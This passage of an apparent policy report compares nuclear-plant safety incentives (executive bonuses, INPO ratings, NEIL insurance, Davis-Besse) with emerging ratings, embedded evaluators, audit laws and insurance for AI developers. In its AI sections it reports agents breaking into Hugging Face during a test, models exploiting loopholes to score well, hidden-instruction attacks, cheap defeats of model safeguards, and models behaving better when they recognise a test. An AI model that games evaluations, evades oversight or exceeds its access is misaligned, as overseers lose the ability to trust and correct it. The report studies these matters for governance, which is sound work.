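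Once results were far outside the range of the goals, the bonus formula gave executives no incentive to change what they were doing. By the end of the year, TVA could have spent another $312 million without reducing the bonus. A modest improvement at the reactors would not have raised it either, because the nuclear loss rate would have had to fall from 9.84 to 2.77 percent to add anything.

The alternative is to pay no bonus unless the plants meet a minimum standard. Duke has a softer rule of this kind for earnings, which it calls a circuit breaker, but no similar rule for its reactors. For 2025, if earnings per share had been below $6.22, Duke would have reduced the payments on its other measures, potentially to the same percentage as the payment for earnings. At $6.15, that would have been about 44%. Actual earnings per share were $6.31, so the rule had no effect.

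If TVA had applied a strict condition to its nuclear score, Moul would have lost the whole $1,396,500 instead of the part that depended on the score. Executives could not have offset a bad nuclear year with fewer power cuts. But the difference between 94.3 and 94.4 would also have been worth more than a million dollars to him, whereas reaching the threshold was worth $106,875 under the weighted plan. When more money depends on a single threshold, executives have a stronger reason to delay a shutdown or dispute a figure if the score is close. If a breakdown early in the year puts the minimum out of reach, the condition gives them no reason to improve for the rest of the year.

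Bad luck would be less likely to make executives miss a condition based on the plant rating. A board could, for example, withhold bonuses if INPO gave any of the company's plants a 4 or a 5. INPO rarely gives a 5, and it reported fewer low grades in 2025, so executives would seldom risk losing their bonuses. The condition would therefore do little to improve an average plant, but it would stop a company from paying large bonuses while INPO considered one of its plants seriously deficient.

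The board also has to be willing to enforce the condition. Directors may fear that executives will leave, or may not blame them for one plant's troubles. TVA's board had the power to reduce the long-term awards for 2025 but paid the calculated amounts. None of the nine executives whose annual bonuses TVA reported had an individual multiplier below 100 percent, and two had 115 percent.

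## Is there evidence that these financial links make plants safer?

US nuclear plants run far more reliably than they did in 1980, but nobody appears to have shown that insurance prices or executive pay caused any of the improvement. Regulation, ownership and the plants also changed over the same years. The closest test examined whether owners run safer plants when a shutdown costs them more. It found weak evidence that they do, which other researchers dispute. Research on insurance premiums suggests that insurers had their own view of the risk, but not that their prices changed that risk. INPO and NEIL hold most of the records that could settle the question.

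### How much plants have improved

In the early 1970s, US reactors produced less than half the electricity they could have. By 2010 this share, called the capacity factor, was almost 91 percent (Taylor and Wolak 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). It reached 93.4 percent in 2018, a record at the time, according to NEI. Much of the gain came from shorter refuelling shutdowns, which now take about a third as long as in the 1990s.

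The number of unplanned shutdowns across the industry also fell by a factor of six between the late 1980s and 2019. By the end of 2018, according to INPO, workers' injury rates and total radiation doses were a seventh of their 1980s levels.

The NRC's findings show a similar trend. About 75 percent of plants were in the top category of its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000, its first year, and all of them were at the end of 2019. The record has slipped a little since, with Watts Bar and Hope Creek in the second category for 2025. The top category is easier to reach than it sounds, because the NRC set many of its thresholds so that about 95 percent of plants would pass if they performed as they had in 1997 and 1998.

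None of these figures measures the chance of a meltdown, which has to be estimated with models. NEI says that, based on the NRC's models and data, the risk of serious fuel damage at a range of representative plants is three to seven times lower than before. NEI represents the industry and wants regulation to rely more on such models, so its estimate deserves more caution than a count of shutdowns.

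### Why the trend cannot separate the causes

NEI credits the improvement to the owners' safety culture, the NRC, INPO and a shift in focus to the equipment that matters most to safety. It does not name insurance or bonuses among the causes.

Taylor and Wolak call INPO "a major factor" in the gains, but they attribute its influence mainly to the fear that one accident could close every plant. They quote Walter McCarthy, then head of Detroit Edison, who told other nuclear chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". If companies listened to INPO because of that fear, they might have listened just as closely without NEIL ever seeing an evaluation report.

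Operators also had a lot to learn in 1980. The average US reactor had run for only six or seven years, according to *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), a study for the NRC. Operators would probably have improved with practice under almost any arrangement.

Some weak plants closed, which raises the industry average without making any remaining plant safer. NEI compared the NRC's results since 2000 with and without the closed plants and found little difference. The comparison does not cover the 1980s and 1990s, when performance improved fastest.

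The deeper problem is that the insurance link hardly varied from plant to plant. Every US operator belonged to INPO, and NEIL came to insure nearly all of them, so there is no group of similar plants outside the system for comparison. A useful test needs some plants whose owners faced stronger financial incentives than others.

### The plants that changed hands

Electricity deregulation came close to that test. Around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power on competitive markets. Price-regulated utilities could usually recover their costs from customers, but the new owners lost income whenever a reactor stopped.

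Some policymakers feared that the buyers would cut corners. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this using difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sold reactors went from 1.2 unsafe events a year to 0.6, while the others went from 1.1 to 0.7. The sold reactors improved by 0.6, but the others improved by 0.4 without being sold, so the estimated effect of the sale is 0.2 fewer events a year. This assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the sales.

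Hausman looked at fires, serious NRC enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and unplanned events that signal a malfunction, adjusting for the reactors' size and technology. All four measures fell at the sold reactors relative to the rest. She describes the individual estimates as noisy because unsafe events are rare, and concludes only that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

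The sold reactors were also running more. Earlier research found that their output rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year in total, and Karney confirmed the increase with more years of data in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019). More can go wrong when reactors run for more hours, so even an unchanged number of events would have been a good result.

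The safety finding has held up less well than the output finding. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned reactor shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. A real change in how owners ran their plants should also appear in other years, unless it took most of a decade to develop. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in the same journal, in *Comment*. Lei and Tsai's paper covers only shutdowns, so it does not test her results on fires, enforcement and radiation exposure.

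Even if Hausman is right, the sales changed other things besides the owners' exposure to lost income. Many buyers already ran several reactors and brought their own managers and procedures, so better operators could explain the improvement. She thinks the two explanations are connected, since owners who lose money from shutdowns have more reason to improve management and maintenance.

The study also suggests that adjusting insurance premiums has at most a small effect on safety. As the South Texas example showed, a 35-day shutdown could cost far more than the yearly gap between the best and worst premiums. If researchers disagree over whether exposure to losses that large improved safety, they would have little hope of detecting the effect of a premium adjustment in the same data.

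Hausman notes three limits to her findings. She could not directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. Her result also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because otherwise an owner could keep earning money while taking risks. Finally, an owner about to close a plant permanently has no future income from it to protect, and so might skip repairs.

Taylor and Wolak are more worried about the market owners. A utility gains little from taking risks when regulators set its income, but Taylor and Wolak argue that changes in the industry have since created conflicts between safety and a company's finances like those at banks. Both views could be right. A market owner has good reason to prevent the breakdowns that stop production every few years, but much less reason to spend money preventing an accident that might happen once in thousands of years and would cost more than the company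 is worth.

### What premiums implied about risk in 1981

A premium can influence safety only if it reflects risk. Chernick and colleagues made an unusually direct attempt to find out what risk nuclear insurers assumed. They were designing an insurance pool to pay for dismantling reactors and needed to know how often an accident would wreck one. Because there had been so few accidents, they inferred this from the premiums that owners were already paying.

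An insurer's premium has to cover its expected losses and expenses. Most of the losses come from rare, very large accidents. The chance of such an accident in one reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) is therefore roughly:

chance = premium × share of losses from large accidents × share of premium left after expenses ÷ payment for a large accident

For property insurance from ANI's pool, the lowest premium was $1 million and the maximum payout was $300 million. After expenses, 70 percent of the premium was left, and large accidents made up 75 percent of losses, so $525,000 of the premium went toward large accidents. Dividing that by the maximum payout gives about 1 in 571. The highest premium, $1.75 million, gives 1 in 327.

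Chernick and colleagues then adjusted for the interest that insurers earn before paying claims, for refunds and for retrospective premiums.

| Insurer and cover | Implied chance of a large loss per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| ANI, claims from the public | 1 in 571 to 1 in 219 |
| ANI, property damage | 1 in 622 to 1 in 307 |
| Nuclear Mutual Limited, property damage | 1 in 2,173 to 1 in 277 |
| NEIL, long outages | 1 in 757 to 1 in 64 |

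The ranges for the two mutuals are wide because a mutual can charge a low premium and collect the rest after an accident. In 1981 Nuclear Mutual Limited could demand up to 14 times a member's premium, and NEIL up to five times. A mutual's premium is therefore a poor guide to its estimate of the risk, so the study relied mainly on ANI. The study's estimate was about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200.

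The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as the Rasmussen report, put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000, give or take a factor of five. The insurers' figure was 50 times higher. If ANI had believed the Rasmussen figure and assumed that every core melt would cost it the full $160 million, it would have needed only about $12,700 a year from each reactor for liability cover. It charged an average of $380,000.

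The two figures describe slightly different events. The Rasmussen report focused on accidents that release a lot of radiation, but an insurer can lose hundreds of millions on an accident that releases very little, as at Three Mile Island. Chernick and colleagues also acknowledged that the Rasmussen estimate might be biased, that insurers might have used different information, or that their own formula might leave something out. They thought the insurers' view was more useful for pricing insurance.

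The operating record in 1981 was too short to show which estimate was right. US light-water reactors, the standard type, had run for 517 reactor-years with one such accident. That rate of 1 in 517 is close to the insurers' figure, but with only one event, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. The insurers may also have been reacting to Three Mile Island, in which case the match between their premiums and the record means little.

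Since then, US reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another accident like it. At a rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years, about ten would have happened. Either the insurers overestimated the danger in 1981 or plants became much safer afterwards, and probably both.

### Do safer plants pay less?

An insurer can accurately estimate the average reactor's risk without giving any owner a reason to improve. In 1981, ANI's annual liability premiums for a site with one reactor ranged from $273,000 to $750,000. The differences came mainly from the reactor's size and the number of people and value of property nearby, which managers cannot change.

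ANI's engineering rating factor also adjusts for performance. Gudgel reports a relationship between plants' insurance premiums and key measures of nuclear safety. This is the closest to direct evidence on the insurance link, but it doesn't show whether premiums affect safety or the reverse.

If ANI gave credits to the plants with the cleanest NRC records and surcharges to those with the worst, low premiums would go with good safety even if every manager ignored the cost. A correlation is therefore good evidence that the insurer can tell safer plants from less safe ones, which any incentive requires. To show that premiums also changed behaviour, a researcher would have to find that plants improved more after a surcharge than similar plants without one. Even then, the improvement might be due to the extra NRC inspections that the same poor record would have brought.

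Gudgel's doctoral dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), concludes more broadly that insurance "can improve the safety posture of firms", based on case studies of nuclear power, pollution and cyberattacks on hospitals and other health organisations. Its new database covers the health care breaches, so it provides no evidence about reactors.

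Insurance can also make plants less safe, because of moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' inspections, conditions and pricing prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes. He expects insurance to work best for rare catastrophes that hurt bystanders, because customers and markets do little to discourage the risk beforehand and managers tend to be overconfident about it. Nuclear accidents fit that description. However, his argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how much insurers helped nuclear plants. He also works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer.

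### Davis-Besse

The corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio is the strongest case against relying on any of these incentives. In March 2002, workers found that acid in the cooling water had been leaking for years through a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel and had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only the thin stainless steel lining inside the lid, which was not designed to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water, was still doing so.

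The NRC's public indicators had given almost no warning. Its staff had wanted owners of reactors like this one to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001, but let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that wanting to spare the owner, FirstEnergy, the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced that decision.

FirstEnergy's own review blamed its managers for putting production first and doing the minimum that the rules required. It reportedly also found that the company's bonuses at senior levels rewarded production more than safety. The bonuses may not have caused the neglect, since managers with flat salaries might have made the same choices. But this is the clearest known example of a nuclear company's pay plan rewarding the wrong priorities while a serious fault developed.

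The prospect of losing income did not prevent the neglect either. The plant stayed shut for about two years, which cost far more than cleaning and inspecting the lid properly in the 1990s would have. The managers had apparently not believed that the leak could do so much damage. A financial penalty discourages people only from taking risks they recognise, which is one argument for having outsiders inspect the plant.

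INPO inspected Davis-Besse, and its rating in the years before 2002 would help show why the problem went uncorrected. If the rating was a 3 or a 4, INPO's evaluators had seen that the plant was badly run, and the pressure on the owner was too weak. If it was a 1 or a 2, they had missed the problem, and any discount or bonus tied to the rating would have rewarded FirstEnergy while the reactor's lid corroded.

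The statistical studies could also miss a problem like the one at Davis-Besse. A corroding lid causes no shutdowns or fires until it fails, so the plant could have looked safe in data such as Hausman's.

### Who can check a secret rating?

Critics can reasonably say that INPO's ratings deserve no trust because nobody outside the industry can test them. Defenders usually reply that the insurer and other plant owners, who most need to test the ratings, can do so. NEIL sees INPO's reports and pays for accidents, so it would lose money by relying on ratings that were a poor guide. Other owners lend staff to evaluation teams and would share the cost of a disaster.

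Some advocates of private regulation took this argument further. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, an essay from around the time of INPO's founding, proposed abolishing the NRC and the Price-Anderson Act and having a standards body report to the insurers, with INPO as the prototype.

Insurers can check INPO's ratings. ANI says its own engineers inspect US nuclear facilities and evaluate risks for underwriting and premium rating, so it need not rely on INPO alone. Insurers could also compare the ratings with losses from accidents less severe than a meltdown. Chernick and colleagues listed five accidental outages of 28 to 72 weeks between 1975 and 1980, including a cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama and a turbine failure at Rancho Seco in California.

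NEIL would need patience, though. Suppose 80 reactors have a rating of 1 or 2 and a 3 percent chance each year of a long breakdown, while 15 have a worse rating and a 6 percent chance. The rating would then be a very good guide, because the reactors with worse ratings have twice the risk. Over ten years, NEIL would expect 24 breakdowns in the first group and 9 in the second. If the ratings were worthless, there would still be about a one in fifteen chance that the second group had 9 or more of those 33 breakdowns. After a decade, NEIL could reasonably suspect that the ratings worked, but it could not be sure.

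Nobody can check whether the ratings predict meltdowns, because meltdowns are too rare. At the Rasmussen report's rate, 95 reactors would have one about every 210 years. NEIL and INPO's members know more than the public about whether ratings predict breakdowns, but little more than anyone else about whether they predict a catastrophe.

The reply is also weak because NEIL's owners are the companies that INPO rates, so if the ratings turned out to be unreliable, the people who found out would have little reason to announce it. The money at stake gives them a reason to correct the rating system quietly, which would protect the public almost as well, but outsiders could not tell whether they had done so.

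### What data would settle it

A researcher would need these records for every reactor and every year since the 1980s:

- the INPO rating and the date of the visit behind it
- the premium, with any credit, surcharge or change in the deductible for performance
- the weight of any INPO measure in the bonuses of the plant's executives
- claims, long outages, NRC findings and events that came close to an accident

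The simplest question is whether ratings predict trouble. If plants with a 3 went on to have more serious NRC findings and near misses than plants with a 1, and no one could have used public data at the time to tell the two groups apart, INPO's evaluators would be adding information. This test requires only old ratings, which INPO could share with researchers confidentially.

Finding out whether the money makes plants safer is harder. NEIL would have to disclose when it changed how it rewards performance, so that researchers could check whether the plants with the most to gain improved faster. A change that affected every plant equally on the same day wouldn't help, for the same reason that the long trend doesn't.

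Executive pay is the easiest link to study, because listed companies publish their bonus measures every year. Companies add and drop nuclear measures at different times, so researchers could use Hausman's method to compare plants before and after a change. They could judge safety by the NRC's public findings, but not by the figure the bonus rewards, since managers can manipulate it. They would also have to account for why the board made the change. A company that adds a safety measure after a bad year will probably improve anyway, because bad years are partly bad luck and a worried board makes many other changes at the same time.

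## Does any rating of AI developers exist that money could be tied to?

As of December 2026, no rating of AI developers has everything that makes INPO's plant rating useful to an insurer or a board. A non-profit grades the companies publicly, but it relies mostly on what they choose to publish. Outside evaluators, who began working inside Anthropic in October and are starting at OpenAI, do not give grades. California has passed laws on who may audit AI companies, but the laws do not require audits.

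INPO's rating has five features that matter here: evaluators with inside access, the same criteria for every plant, scores that can be compared between plants and over time, regular re-evaluation, and consequences for the owner.

The nearest AI equivalents each lack at least two of these.

| Candidate | Inside access | Shared criteria | Comparable result | Repetition | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
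| INPO plant rating | Yes | Yes | 1 to 5 | About every two years | Insurance, pressure from peers |
| AI Safety Index | No | Yes | Grade and score | Twice a year | Publicity |
| AIUC-1 certificate | To the product | Yes | Pass only | Through renewal | Sales, possibly insurance |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | No | None | Expected | Publicity |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Partial | No | None | Pilots, with more planned | Publicity, a board committee |
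| Frontier Model Forum | No | Guidance | None | None | None known |

### Public grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to a ranking of AI developers. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July. The index covers 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute's staff gather the evidence, and seven outside experts give each company a letter grade in the areas they know, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages their grades within each area, then averages the six areas.

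| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Anyone can read the grades and rank the companies, whereas INPO keeps its ratings confidential. But the grades are based mostly on public documents, plus a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and cannot easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. The index has no way to uncover unrecorded problems like those INPO's evaluators found at the Hatch nuclear plant, where nobody had entered the faults in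 the plant's own maintenance system.

A company can also raise its score without becoming safer. One of the six areas is information sharing, in which xAI got a D, worth 1.0. If xAI had matched Anthropic's B+, worth 3.3, its overall score would have risen by about 0.38, to 1.03, and it would have moved from seventh place to fifth. Publishing more documents and signing voluntary codes would have earned it much of that increase. The same area includes whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which an insurer might consider irrelevant to its losses.

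Four companies' grades fell between the two editions. Some of the decline may reflect changes in the index, since the institute added one expert and two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use. Some of it probably reflects changes at the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

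Other ratings are more precise but narrower. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies from 0 to 100 each year on how much they disclose about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 between 2024 and 2025, but cautions that the criteria also changed. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Because the index measures only disclosure, a company with a dangerous model could score well by describing it in full.

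Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker in December 2026 that tests models directly on 17 benchmarks. One measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8 percent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Another measures how often attackers succeed by hiding instructions in material the model reads, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3 percent. Google could therefore rank near the bottom or at the top, depending on which model and which danger a board or insurer chose. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, although it is releasing 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open models did badly.

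### The AIUC-1 certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that wants insurers to use AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents. These are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A company whose product passes an audit gets a certificate it can show to customers. As with other commercial certificates, the company seeking it would normally pay for the audit.

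AIUC's founders and a consultant to the company argue for this approach in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist). They say smaller AI vendors need insurance to win contracts with large companies, and must adopt the safeguards insurers demand to get it. If so, the certificate would have real consequences. They have a commercial interest in the argument, and they concede that nobody yet has sophisticated risk models for the most advanced AI systems.

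A certificate cannot rank companies, because every company that passes gets the same one. It also covers something different from INPO's rating. An insurer would learn little from a customer-service agent's certificate about whether the developer of the underlying model could contain that model during training and testing.

Some of the people involved also have ties to more than one of these organizations. Trout and colleagues disclose that Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, sits on the board of METR, the non-profit now evaluating Anthropic and OpenAI. Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, used to work at Anthropic and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, whose benchmarks the AI Safety Index uses. These ties need not be disqualifying, since INPO also depends on a small circle of experts, but an insurer relying on several of these sources would have fewer independent opinions than it appeared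 to have.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised such evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic has gone further so far. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing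 one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs permission to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires, among other conditions, that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is generous, because a bank can't choose its inspectors or end the arrangement.

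OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They will examine different things:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
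- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could include its most capable ones. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

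Conversations with staff are more restricted. If an employee OpenAI has not cleared in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. INPO keeps its reports from outsiders so that workers will speak freely. The requirement to involve OpenAI could instead discourage employees from speaking, because the company would know who wanted to talk.

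More access would not solve everything, because outside reviewers may have too few people to make use of it. Three researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work often left out key details or was wrong, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). By comparison, INPO has usually sent 18 to 25 people to review a single plant.

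None of these arrangements will produce a ranking. The assessors at OpenAI are answering different questions, and METR will study one training run at OpenAI but a much wider range of risks at Anthropic. OpenAI told NPR (in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio) that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own four areas and seven principles for assessors in September. A common grading scale would have to come from the evaluators, several developers together or a government.

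### The Frontier Model Forum

Like INPO, the Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that rival companies set up and pay for. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Forum has written guidance on outside assessments, including what it calls "methodology reviews", in which outsiders check how a developer tested a model. It does not appear to inspect or grade its members, or to have any way to penalise them.

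One outside review shows why AI developers might struggle to start peer reviews like INPO's. METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had tested its gpt-oss models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because it considered the draft confidential. METR agreed but kept its conclusions. A developer that objects to a non-profit discussing a draft is unlikely to let rivals' engineers read its training code. AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas most utilities had their own territories when they founded INPO, so they had much less to lose by opening their plants to one another.

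### Laws that could require audits

California now regulates AI auditors but does not make anyone hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* and Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) also report the signing. Weil (2026), *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is out of date on this point because it was written in late July and says SB 813 had failed.

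SB 813 lets the state recognise "independent verification organizations". A developer can choose to be audited, which may reduce its liability if its AI causes harm. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone not registered with the state from auditing compliance with state law. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could impair their judgement. Goodfire, for example, probably could not audit training controls it had helped OpenAI fix.

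An executive order on 18 September brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier developers. Even then, an audit would show whether a company had complied with state law, but not how much safer it was than a competitor.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by making the largest developers hire licensed verification organizations to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Members of both parties introduced it in the House in July 2026, and it does not appear to have become law. Connecticut has created a pilot that lets it approve up to five such organizations, and certification would help companies in court. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute listed in July among state laws in force or about to take effect.

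Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. He expects verifiers to compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Supporters reply that the state can revoke the licence of a lenient verifier. Weil answers that the state would need technical expertise to do this, and that the reason for using private verifiers was that the state lacks that expertise.

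INPO's members also pay for their evaluations, but they cannot switch to a more lenient evaluator, and they would share the cost of a disaster at a plant INPO had rated too highly. A licensing system for AI verifiers would need a substitute for both constraints. Weil's proposed substitute is to make developers buy liability insurance, so that the insurer loses money if it misjudges them.

### Why a developer is harder to score than a reactor

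A plant rating can be two years old and still describe the same reactor, run by many of the same people. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading AI models. Testers defeated those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). By December, all four developers had released newer models, which the July results did not cover.

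An evaluator could rate the developer's practices instead, much as INPO rates how people run a plant and not just its equipment. Practices can also change quickly, as when developers weakened their pledges to pause, but they probably last longer than a model.

The danger being measured also changes, because a new model may be able to do things that its predecessor could not, whereas a reactor's power barely changes between visits. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute. If attackers can get past two models' safeguards equally often, the more capable model is more dangerous, but a score for safeguards alone would rate them the same.

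There are also too few developers to test whether a rating works. Suppose four developers have good ratings and a 10 percent chance each year of a serious incident, and five have bad ratings and a 20 percent chance. Over three years, the first group would have about one incident and the second about three. If the ratings were worthless, the second group would still have at least three of the four incidents about 40 percent of the time. In the earlier example with 95 reactors, the corresponding chance after ten years was about 7 percent.

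Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo and OpenAI have shown that models' awareness of evaluation affects what they do. Suppose one model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. It would misbehave in only 0.2 percent of tests. A second model that misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks and never recognises a test would misbehave in 1 percent of tests. The first model would look five times safer in testing but be twice as likely to misbehave in real tasks.

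A control-room crew may also be more careful while INPO is watching, but evaluators can still inspect the valves and repair records. The closest equivalent for AI is the record of what models did in ordinary work inside the company, which Apollo plans to examine at OpenAI. Outsiders who can only test a released model do not have that record, so inside access may matter even more for AI than for reactors.

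## Could insurers do for AI developers what NEIL does for nuclear plants?

Insurers could do part of the job, but probably only if governments made developers buy insurance. In mid-2026, specialist AI policies paid at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, many large insurers were allowed to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, and the biggest developers carried most of their own risk. Under the main proposals, AI insurers would also mostly pay for harm to other people, as ANI does in the nuclear industry, whereas NEIL pays plant owners for their own losses.

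### What insurers cover and exclude

More than 60 US property and liability insurance groups, including AIG, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway, have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from coverage, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Regulators have reportedly approved more than 80 percent of the requests. W.R. Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover in a lawsuit that mentions AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

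Insurers that have permission to exclude AI may not do so, and AIG says it has no current plans to. Until insurers change their wording, many ordinary policies may cover AI without mentioning it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate, warns that nobody has priced most of this "silent" cover. Such policies may account for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, according to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and see them as a way to sell new policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC does sell AI policies, although researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI also worked on its report.

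Silent cover can fail when a customer needs it. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. Those claims were not about AI, but an AI developer could also learn from a court that it was not insured.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers expressly covered some of the threats, excluded others and left the rest unclear.

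A few insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has offered a policy since 2018 that pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers up to $25 million for errors such as invented answers, and AIUC covers up to $50 million. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policy in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, which excludes businesses that merely use ChatGPT.

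Insurers have reasons to hesitate. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged in 2025 that generative AI failed three of the nine usual tests of whether a risk is insurable. Two problems are that insurers cannot see how their customers use AI and that nobody can say what a typical loss costs. CSIS lists losses ranging from the C$812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost it to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

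The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about whether AI can be insured would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because insurers were already paying some claims under existing policies and a market for dedicated AI coverage would follow. CSIS is more worried and wants governments to step in, partly by licensing private auditors for AI. Fathom, the non-profit that developed that idea, sponsored the CSIS paper.

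### How frontier developers insure themselves

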